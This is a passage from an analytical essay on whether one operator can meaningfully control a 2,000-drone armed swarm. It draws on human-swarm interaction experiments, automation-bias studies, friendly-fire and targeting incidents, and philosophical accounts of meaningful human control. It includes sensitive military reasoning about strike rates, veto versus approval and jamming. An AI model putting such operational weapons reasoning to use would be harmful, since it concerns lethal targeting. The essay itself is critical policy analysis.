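With a delay, people waited to see what their last order had done, and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found significantly fewer targets unless they had the predictive display. People with no delay intervened most often and found the most targets on average. So the experiment shows that frequent orders can leave a swarm less connected, but not that an operator should always give fewer of them. Walker and colleagues found that people could do well either by waiting for the robots to agree on a direction or by using the spacing rule to hold them together.

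The time a swarm needs to settle will depend on its software. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating this time from how long ago the last order was given, how accurately the robots are keeping to their direction and how well they are holding together. An interface could then warn the operator that a new order would disrupt the swarm.

If the operator in the 2,000-drone case sees a bus approaching a target in the town, ordering the whole swarm to search elsewhere could cause hundreds of drones to change their routes and perhaps their targets. An order to hold fire need not have this effect. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, the stop command switched off each robot's motors without the robots having to agree on anything first. Designers of an armed swarm could likewise keep the order to hold fire separate from orders about where to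 go, so that an operator never has to wait for the swarm to settle before stopping a strike, though the order would still have to reach the drones.

### What a summary display hides

If an operator commands a swarm as a group, it makes sense to display it as a group too. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for a person supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones each. Each group had to find several possible sites and move to the best one. Drones that supported a site recruited others to inspect it, and once 60 of the 200 supported it, the group began to commit to it. The operator could add support for a site, ten drones at a time, or tell the group to abandon it. Once a site had enough support, the operator could also order the group to move there.

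Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays. One showed all 800 drones as coloured marks on a map. The other showed each group as a single icon with four parts, one for each stage of the decision, and each part grew brighter as more drones reached that stage. The teams of people and drones performed better with the icons, and differences in individual ability mattered less. The value of the sites that people chose did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants at one university used the first display and participants at another used the second, so the displays may not account for all of the improvement.

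The icon could show an operator that 60 drones favoured a site, but not where those drones were or what any of them had detected. It also didn't show whether they had assessed the site independently or had mostly followed a few early visitors. These omissions may be harmless when the drones are choosing a site to move to. But if they were choosing a target to attack, an operator could easily take the number of drones in agreement as a sign that they were right.

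*FleetScape*, a more recent study, tested six experienced pilots as they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. At intervals, the simulation was paused and the display hidden while the pilots answered questions about the mission and the drones. Their average score on the progress of the mission fell only slightly, from 0.76 out of 1 with five drones to 0.70 with fifteen, but their score on the condition of the drones fell from 0.86 to 0.61. With so few pilots the figures are rough, but they suggest that an operator can keep a fair idea of how a mission is going while losing track of the drones' condition.

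With 15 drones, the pilots mostly let the software fly and responded to alerts. *FleetScape* also hides drones outside the area the pilot has zoomed in on, though a small map and a status board still cover the whole fleet. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but operators often still need to look at individual drones to find out what has gone wrong. To do that, they have to know, or be told, which drone to look at.

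A camera view from one drone has the opposite drawback, because it hides parts of the swarm and its surroundings. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 people used a first-person view to steer a simulated swarm through obstacle courses. A view from above shows how far the swarm extends and where the obstacles are. An operator checking a target would probably need both views and would have to spend time switching between them.

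How well operators understand the situation seems to matter. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), Wattearachchi and colleagues measured this while people guided robots around hazards the robots did not know about. People who noticed more of what was happening, or could better predict what would happen next, tended to do better at the task. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, explain that giving a swarm more autonomy reduces the operator's workload but can also make the operator less aware of the situation. As an example of too much trust, they cite an experiment in which people in an emergency evacuation followed a robot even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route.

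Designers could try to correct misplaced trust by having the software explain its choices or report its confidence. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses swarms in crisis management, warns that this can create a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard meets a formal requirement for explanation but gives the operator no real means to "verify, contest, or correct the underlying classification". The paper argues this without experimental evidence, and none of the display experiments described above tested it, because none asked people to catch a target that the software had misidentified.

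In the 2,000-drone case, the display might label an object an armoured vehicle with 94 per cent confidence. The operator could not tell from that number whether the label was wrong. He or she would need a recent picture of the object, enough time to study it and a way to reject that one target without disturbing the rest of the swarm.

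## Approving or vetoing each strike

Armed forces often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will decide on every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the 2026 war with Iran, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). For a swarm, this could mean that the weapons wait for an operator to approve each strike, or that they go ahead unless the operator vetoes it. A slow operator delays the swarm in the first case and lets mistakes through in the second.

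### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, set out five levels of human supervisory control in 2016:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
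5. Software selects a target and starts the attack without any human involvement.

The operator in Maryland who picked five aim points on a tank was working at level 1. Approval is level 3 and veto is level 4. Sharkey considered level 1 the ideal if the person knows what is happening around the target, has time to think about who else might be hurt, and can quickly stop the attack. He thought level 2 might be acceptable if the person deliberated over each choice. He rejected levels 3 and 4 because people tend to accept what a machine suggests, and a short veto deadline leaves them even less time to question it.

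But approval can work. In the Pentagon's trial in June 2026, human commanders rejected the white pickups that the software had proposed as targets. The operator in the 2,000-drone case would have to judge proposed targets like these about 300 times in an hour.

### Twelve seconds per strike

If the 300 proposals arrive at even intervals, the operator has 12 seconds for each. In that time he or she has to find the object in the camera feed, decide whether it is one of the brigade's armoured vehicles, look for civilians nearby and respond.

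Strike proposals probably won't arrive evenly, because drones that find a column of vehicles will all report it at about the same time. Suppose 150 of an hour's 300 proposals come in the first ten minutes, or one every 4 seconds. An operator who takes 12 seconds to check each one can check only 50 of them in that time.

Under approval, the other 100 wait in a queue. The last of them waits about 20 minutes, and by then the vehicle may have driven away or a bus may have stopped beside it. New proposals keep arriving, so the operator doesn't clear the queue until the end of the hour. The waiting drones use up their batteries, and the enemy can shoot at them. The operator will be under pressure to approve faster or in batches.

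Under a veto with a 30-second limit, like the one Cummings and Mitchell gave some of their participants, those 100 strikes go ahead without anyone looking at them. An operator who doesn't veto a strike could agree with it, be busy with another target, or never have received the proposal. The mission log would record each case the same way, as a strike that nobody vetoed.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the proposals (6) are wrong and that these are spread evenly among the rest. Suppose also that the operator catches half of the wrong ones he or she looks at.

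| | Approval | Veto within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals the operator looks at | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong proposals the operator stops | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong strikes | 3 | 4 |
| Longest wait before a strike | About 20 minutes | 30 seconds |

The difference in wrong strikes is small because the operator still sees 200 of the 300 proposals under veto. It would be very large with 3,000 proposals, because the operator could still check only 300 in the hour. Under approval, the swarm would carry out at most 300 strikes, about 3 of them wrong, and the other 2,700 proposals would lapse. Under veto, about 57 wrong strikes would go ahead. Approval limits the swarm to the number of strikes one person can check in an hour. This limits the harm it can do, but also its military value, which gives commanders a reason to prefer a veto.

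### Would an operator catch half?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how military people handle wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

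When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove this.

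If the operator in the 2,000-drone case let through 8.3 per cent of the wrong proposals, only one wrong strike would go ahead in every two missions. But the cadets had an easier job. They decided before they saw the recommendation, whereas the operator would see the software's proposal first. They also had ten pictures to judge rather than 300 proposals, and about half of the recommendations they received were wrong. An operator who sees 49 correct proposals for every wrong one has much less reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

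Rare errors are harder to spot even without a machine's advice. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Later experiments by other psychologists found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see. An operator may have only seconds to correct a hasty approval of a strike.

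Attention also fades with time. In an experiment from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Judging 300 proposals would be a much busier task, so the comparison is loose, but the operator would have to stay alert for twice that long.

Operators' own experience could encourage them to approve too readily. Suppose the operator catches 3 of the 6 wrong proposals but also rejects 5 per cent of the 294 correct ones, which is about 15. Five out of six rejections would then be mistakes. A commander who reviewed them afterwards might well tell the operator to trust the software more.

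More accurate software would still reduce the harm. If 10 per cent of 300 proposals were wrong and the operator caught 80 per cent of the errors, 6 wrong strikes would go ahead. If 2 per cent were wrong and the operator caught half of them, 3 would go ahead. But the operator would have prevented 24 wrong strikes with the worse software and only 3 with the better one. As software improves, the operator's checks provide a smaller share of the protection.

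None of these experiments reproduces the operator's job, and tests of the software don't supply the missing evidence. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticises current evaluations of AI for targeting because they reveal little about how people use it under stress and time pressure, or whether people come to rely on it too much.

### Airliners, friendly jets and 20-second checks

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard (Baker, 2026, *Kill Chain*). The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.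 The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them.

In this case, people trusted a machine too little. The captain authorised the attack himself, with a large crew to help him and minutes rather than seconds to decide. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee a sound decision, even when the machine has the right information.

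During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews trusted their Patriot air defence systems too much. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The second crew had not intended to fire, but according to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has reconstructed the incident, the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they made the launchers ready.

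A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to discuss each target. But the Iraqis fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying, so even a small rate of false alarms was dangerous.

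In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems and several such shootdowns. They conclude that as machines took over more of the work, operators went from active control to passive supervision, and their remaining role was "minimal but impossibly complex". They consider strict training necessary but insufficient. This is compatible with the West Point results, since training can make people better at questioning a machine without giving them enough time or information to do so.

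The best-known dispute about rushed approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man. The officers reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

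The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Responsible Statecraft has since repeated the report that approvals took only seconds, but Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, consider that report "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

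The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a 20-second check is too short for meaningful control because it leaves no time to consider how circumstances might change. The swarm's operator would have even less time. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much uncertainty to tolerate. An officer approving a strike could not tell whether that choice was sound, however long the check lasted.

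### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. Their concern covered software that only recommends targets as well as autonomous weapons. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the armed forces or a weapons developer.

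Some retired American generals are more optimistic. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of attack and AI that controls it. Requiring an operator to approve each strike is supposed to keep the software in a supporting role. But if the operator has 12 seconds to decide and approves nearly every strike, the software may in effect control the attack.

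In the war with Iran, American forces struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* That is about 42 an hour across a whole military command. In the 2,000-drone case, one operator handles strikes at seven times that rate.

One of the American strikes hit a girls' school and killed at least 157 people, most of them students. CIGI notes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence, rather than AI, as the likely cause. If so, an officer who studied the same intelligence for an hour might also have approved the target. A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help only if the other source were independent and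 recent. For a moving vehicle, that source might be a soldier who can see it, but most of the 300 targets would have no soldier close enough.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces cannot use a lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions if they caused it by choosing a faster method. This applies to the operator's 12 seconds, because the commander could launch fewer drones, limit how many strikes the drones may propose per minute, or give the operator more help.

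### More people, or fewer checks

Checking targets is easy to divide among several people, because one proposal rarely depends on another. Spending two minutes on each of the 300 proposals would take 600 minutes. Ten people could do this in an hour if they never paused, or 15 if they were busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. To keep up with the rush, when 150 proposals arrive in ten minutes, the force would need about 30 people.

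Thirty people for 2,000 drones would still be far fewer than one pilot for each. This is probably the best argument for requiring approval, because the number of staff depends on the number of strikes instead of the number of drones. But armed forces are buying this software partly to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

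A second reviewer for each target could also help. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, an average of only 1.5 of the 6 errors would get through. But reviewers who know that a colleague has approved a target may look less carefully, and two reviewers who see the same misleading picture may make the same mistake.

The software could instead send the operator only the doubtful cases. Suppose it flags 30 of the 300 proposals, including 4 of the 6 wrong ones. The operator now has two minutes for each of those 30. If that is long enough to catch all 4, only the 2 unflagged wrong strikes go ahead, fewer than when the operator gave every proposal 12 seconds.

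The result depends on who decides what counts as doubtful. If the software uses its own confidence, it will flag the targets it classifies with low confidence but not the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. A system that classified the white pickups as military vehicles with high confidence would never have shown them to a commander. If only one of the 6 errors were among the flagged cases, at least 5 wrong strikes would go ahead. The operator would have little reason to look for the others, since the lack of an alert suggests that nothing is wrong. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, and their experiment was not designed to measure it. Someone must also choose the confidence level below which the software flags a target. A commander who wanted faster strikes could lower that level, and the operator would see fewer cases.

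A better rule would use facts that don't depend on the software's confidence in the target. The commander could require approval for every strike in the town and allow a veto, or no review at all, in open country. If 100 of the 300 proposals were in the town, the operator would have 36 seconds for each. This is still short, but the extra time would go where civilians are most likely to be. The rule would not protect a farmer driving a truck outside the town.

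Sampling avoids having to decide which proposals are doubtful, because the operator checks proposals picked at random. A sample of 30 would again allow two minutes each. But there is a 53 per cent chance that the sample would include none of the 6 wrong proposals, and the operator would not catch any that fell outside it. Sampling is useful for estimating how often the software errs, particularly over many missions, but it cannot replace a check on each strike.

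### One stop command, and a broken radio link

A single command that stops the whole swarm would let the operator act on the legal duty to call off an unlawful attack, for example if the drones began attacking buses.

The command is best suited to large and visible failures, because the operator must notice that something is wrong before using it. If this takes a minute, about five more strikes will happen at the average rate, or 15 during the rush, and a drone in its final dive may be unable to break off. Stopping the swarm also halts the correct strikes, which may be protecting soldiers on the ground, so an operator who has seen one questionable strike among 50 good ones may hesitate. With only six errors scattered over an hour, there may be no obvious moment to use it.

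The operator's decision also has to reach the drones. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but a drone that may strike unless vetoed carries on, because its software cannot distinguish a jammed veto from no veto.

Designers can make a veto safer by having the operator's station send a regular signal that means the permission to attack still stands. The drones would hold their fire if the signal stopped, whether the operator ended it or jamming blocked it. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the signal, so forces that want autonomous drones because they expect jamming would be reluctant to accept this design.

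As a compromise, drones that lose contact could stop attacking in the town but continue in open country, or they could continue for only a few minutes. The commander would have to choose among these rules before launch, because nobody can change a drone's settings once it is out of contact.

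## What "meaningful human control" means, and whether a swarm can meet it

An operator who approves a strike every 12 seconds takes part in every strike, but many people would hesitate to call this control. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it captures that doubt. Article 36, a British campaign group, put it into circulation in an April 2013 paper on the British government's policy, which asked for such control over every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) cites an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02 that had already used the phrase.

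*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, traces the requirement to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

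*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

Launching the 2,000 drones with no limits and no way to stop them would plainly fail this standard, and so would having the operator press a button at every alert without looking at the target. The premises don't settle the cases in between, such as an operator who looks briefly at each target, or a commander who studies the area carefully and then lets the drones attack on their own.

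### What the person must know and be able to do

Roff and Moyes name four elements of human control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out what it is doing and why.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
3. A human acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
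4. Identifiable people answer for what happens.

Most of this is possible without looking at any particular drone. Engineers can test the software before the war, and the commander can study the area before the launch. Roff and Moyes also accept that another system or process may intervene instead of the operator, so a rule that makes drones hold fire when they lose contact might count as intervention.

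They are stricter about attacks. A human must apply legal judgement to each one, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They admit that nobody has defined where one attack ends, and that a single attack can cover several targets. In the 2,000-drone case, a single order might be enough if the whole hour counts as one attack, but the operator needs to make 300 judgements if it counts as 300. Roff and Moyes would resist treating the whole hour as one attack, because the wider the area and the longer the period, the less a commander can foresee.

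The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a higher standard in 2014. ICRAC asked that operators have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. The operator with 12 seconds per strike could not meet this standard.

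Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly anyone in war ever has. Soldiers have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone. A definition that outlaws the sling, they argue, reveals little about what is new in autonomous weapons. They looked instead at how people use existing weapons and found three components of meaningful control:

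1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, well enough to ensure effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control doesn't require a human decision for each strike. In 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles and rockets without a human pressing a button for each one. Horowitz and Scharre count these as under control because people choose the rules, switch the system on and watch it while it runs.

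In the 2,000-drone case, information is the weak component. If reconnaissance shows that only the brigade is moving in the open country, the commander may know enough at launch to judge strikes there lawful. In the town, the commander knows there will be civilian traffic but not where it will be in 40 minutes. Study before launch cannot supply that information, so a person would have to obtain it during the hour for each target.

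### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, both belong to ICRAC, but they think a single standard for every weapon would be either too loose or too strict. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they begin by assigning humans three roles, each of which answers a common objection to autonomous weapons.

The human's role as a "fail-safe actor" is to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this role would remain even if software made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because software makes different mistakes. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily have noticed.

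As an "accountability attractor", the human is close enough to the decision for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, decides whether someone lives or dies.

The moral role is the most disputed. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a robot that kills a combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the taking of a life to checking whether a target is legitimate. Their reply has some force, but it also applies to artillery, which they may not intend, because a crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the lives of the particular people there either.

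One proposal uses "if-then" rules to decide how much human control a weapon needs. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part specifies one of five levels of human control, adapted from Sharkey's. Unless states agree on an exception, a human must choose the target, either unaided or from alternatives that software suggests.

They would allow some exceptions. Approval is enough if planners already chose the target before the mission, or if the weapon operates somewhere without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. A veto is enough only for defences that fire at objects such as incoming shells. They rule out weapons that act without human involvement after launch, unless the area and time are so restricted that the choice of targets can still be reliably traced to a person. They also want more control over weapons that swarm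 or can loiter in search of targets, since either feature makes a weapon harder to predict.

The 2,000-drone case fares badly under these rules. The drones swarm and loiter, the vehicles have crews, and a limit of 400 square kilometres for an hour is loose. Approving each strike would be enough only in open country as empty as a desert. In the town, somebody would have to choose each target. A team of 15 may be able to do that, but one operator could not. A careless designer could also satisfy the wording of the rules without the deliberation Sharkey wanted, by showing the operator a list of 150 vehicles with a button to select them all.

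### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different kind of definition in 2018. They adapted it from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people and machines, and argue that the system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

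- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions lead back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts changed. Suppose the drones destroy 300 armoured vehicles, and no other vehicles happened to be on the roads. The commander got the desired result, but if the drones would have attacked a bus just as readily, they weren't tracking the commander's reasons. The software that proposed attacking white pickups in the Pentagon's June trial seems to have responded to how a truck looks rather than to the reason for attacking one.

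A swarm could satisfy the tracking condition with nobody watching, if its software reliably held fire when civilians came near. It could fail the condition even with a human approving every strike, if the operator had no time to notice the civilians. Tracking is therefore the condition that best suits large numbers of drones, but it requires very good software.

Tracing requires at least one person involved to understand both the software and the town well enough to foresee what the drones may do there, and to accept responsibility for it. This is difficult because that knowledge may be split. An engineer may know how the software classifies vehicles but nothing about the town, while the commander may know the town but not how the software performs among parked buses and farm machinery. The operator may know too little about either.

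Researchers have since tried to make the conditions easier to apply, mostly for automated cars. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask whose reasons a system tracks, and rank those reasons from distant, such as a traveller's plans, to immediate, such as the intention to brake now. In the swarm, the order to destroy the brigade's vehicles is a distant reason, while the operator's wish to spare a particular truck is an immediate one. Software that responds well to the order could still respond badly to the wish.

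Simeon Calvert and colleagues developed a scheme for rating tracing in automated driving. Assessors judge how involved a person is in controlling the system, how well they understand it, and how aware they are of being responsible. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) list four properties that designers can work towards. One is an explicit statement of the conditions in which the system may morally operate. Another is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability and authority to control the system, which would protect an operator who had 12 seconds per strike.

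These schemes still depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. Tracking might allow a more direct test. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 lawful strikes, add a bus beside each target, and find that the drones hold fire 960 times. The software responds to that reason to hold fire 96 per cent of the time. If 30 of the 300 strikes in the mission took place near a bus, about one of those would go ahead when it should not. But the test covers only the reasons engineers thought to include, and somebody still has to decide whether 96 per cent is good enough.

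### Which conditions need a look at each target

None of these accounts requires a person to attend to each drone, so an operator can have meaningful control without being able to watch all 2,000, which is the main concern of the engineering research. The accounts differ on whether a person must attend to each target.

| Account | What someone must do before launch | What someone must do for each target |
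|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Test the system, study the area, settle who is accountable | Judge it, if it counts as a separate attack |
| ICRAC | Plan the attack | Deliberate about it and be able to stop |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Test the weapon, train the operator, learn enough to judge the attack lawful | Nothing, if the earlier information is enough |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Train the operator, apply the agreed rules | Choose it, unless an exception applies |
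| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Build software that responds to the right reasons, understand its likely effects | Nothing, if the system meets both conditions without help |

A swarm with one operator could probably meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard in an uninhabited area, and perhaps Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. In the town, the same swarm would not clearly meet any of the standards unless people judged individual targets or the software recognised civilians very reliably.

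### Mines, shells and missiles

Older weapons also act out of their users' sight, and comparing them with the swarm helps to show which differences matter.

A minefield is simple enough that the soldiers who lay it know exactly what a mine does, so it may meet the tracing condition on the day they finish. But it fails the tracking condition completely, because a mine that goes off under any sufficient weight cannot respond to the difference between a soldier and a child. The soldiers' information also goes out of date while the mines stay active, perhaps for decades. The swarm is better on both counts, since its software is at least meant to tell targets apart and its mission ends after an hour, though a mine has the advantage of staying where someone put it.

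An artillery barrage is closer in scale. A battery might fire 300 shells at one wood where the brigade is hiding. Nobody decides about each shell or can recall one, yet most people would say the commander controls the barrage. The commander chose the place, and the shells land about a minute later, while the information is fresh. In the 2,000-drone case, the commander chooses an area that contains a town, and software chooses 300 places within it over an hour. Both cases involve 300 explosions, so number alone cannot explain why the swarm seems less controlled.

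If the brigade were in the town, a barrage of 300 shells could still kill far more civilians than 300 guided drones, even though a human picked the target. Horowitz and Scharre warn against definitions that would rule out weapons that make civilian casualties less likely. Their warning is fair, but it shows only that control is one consideration among several, and a commander with full control over an attack could still commit an atrocity.

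Amoroso and Tamburrini judge human control of homing missiles by who found the target. When a human picks a tank and the missile follows it, the human has made the decision. They say the same of several missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But the British Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box", an area marked by the operator, and attack what it finds there. They see a gap in human control in this case, because the missile makes the final choice. An early Brimstone that worked only this way did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

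The 2,000-drone case resembles a very large kill box. A Brimstone missile cannot loiter, so its operator needs good reason to believe a target is in the area now, or risks wasting the missile. A commander with drones that can search for an hour doesn't need the same evidence, because the drones can be sent to find out whether a target is there.

A swarm also keeps making choices after launch. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, argues that we should therefore treat swarms as platforms, like ships or aircraft, rather than munitions. People expect to be able to redirect an aircraft after launch, unlike a shell. She concludes that some control after launch is necessary, which is stricter than the comparison with catapults suggests.

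### Control over the swarm and control inside it

Most definitions of meaningful human control were written for one weapon or a few. Verbruggen points out that a swarm involves two relationships, one between the human and the swarm and one among the drones. A scale that assigns a single level of autonomy, like Sharkey's, cannot describe both. For example, an operator might choose every target while the drones decide among themselves how to attack it.

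She distinguishes direct control, in which a person handles each machine, from supervisory control, which takes less attention and lets one person run several machines. Supervisors tire less but get bored more easily, and if an emergency forces them to take over, they need time to work out what is happening. She also describes four ways to organise the drones:

- **Centralised control:** one leader commands every drone.
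- **Hierarchical coordination:** orders pass down through several layers.
- **Coordination by consensus:** the drones settle who does what by voting or by auction.
- **Emergent coordination:** each drone responds only to its neighbours, and a pattern for the whole group arises from this.

A centralised swarm's behaviour is easier to plan, but losing the leader can cripple the swarm. Swarms that coordinate by consensus or emergence survive losses and need less radio contact, so they appeal to armed forces that expect jamming. They are also harder to predict, and if Verbruggen is right, the swarms with the greatest military promise will be the hardest for humans to control.

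Besides prepared tactics, changed settings and leader drones, she describes steering a swarm by altering the surroundings that the drones perceive, for example with virtual "pheromones" that attract them to an area or keep them away. She notes that prepared tactics reflect their designers' intentions, which may differ from the operator's. Among existing air defences, the commander of a ship with the Aegis system writes specific rules before a mission for what it may do, while a Patriot crew chooses from modes that designers programmed. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, a swarm run from a fixed menu may track the reasons of an engineer who never saw the town rather than those of the operator.

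*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), drew on 21 interviews and a workshop with 15 specialists. It divided human involvement into command, control and coordination. Command is the orders humans give. Control is the software architecture that distributes the work, for instance by sending an order to one central drone, to several squad leaders or to the whole swarm. Coordination is how the drones carry out their tasks, for example by following a leader or voting.

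In this scheme, only command is a relationship between a human and a machine. What engineers call control mostly happens between machines, so a developer and a diplomat can both promise "control" of a swarm and mean different things. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that people must increasingly control the swarm as a whole. They reject one interviewee's view that swarms are too unpredictable for appropriate human control.

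Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an operator who chooses a target and authorises the swarm to attack it, while the drones work out which of them is closest and carries the right weapon. This leaves many decisions to the machines, but none that the philosophers or campaigners want humans to keep. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also list target identification among the tasks that swarms leave to algorithms, along with spacing and flight paths. Unlike spacing, which is a technical matter, target identification largely determines who dies in the 2,000-drone case.

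### A swarm that nobody can explain

Emergent coordination raises a harder problem, because engineers often find each drone's rules by trial and error, changing them slightly until the group does what they want. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules produce the group's behaviour. According to Verbruggen, engineers may be able to check that each drone follows its own rules, but this doesn't prove that the swarm will behave properly. She thinks better methods of proof are possible, though they were not common in 2019.

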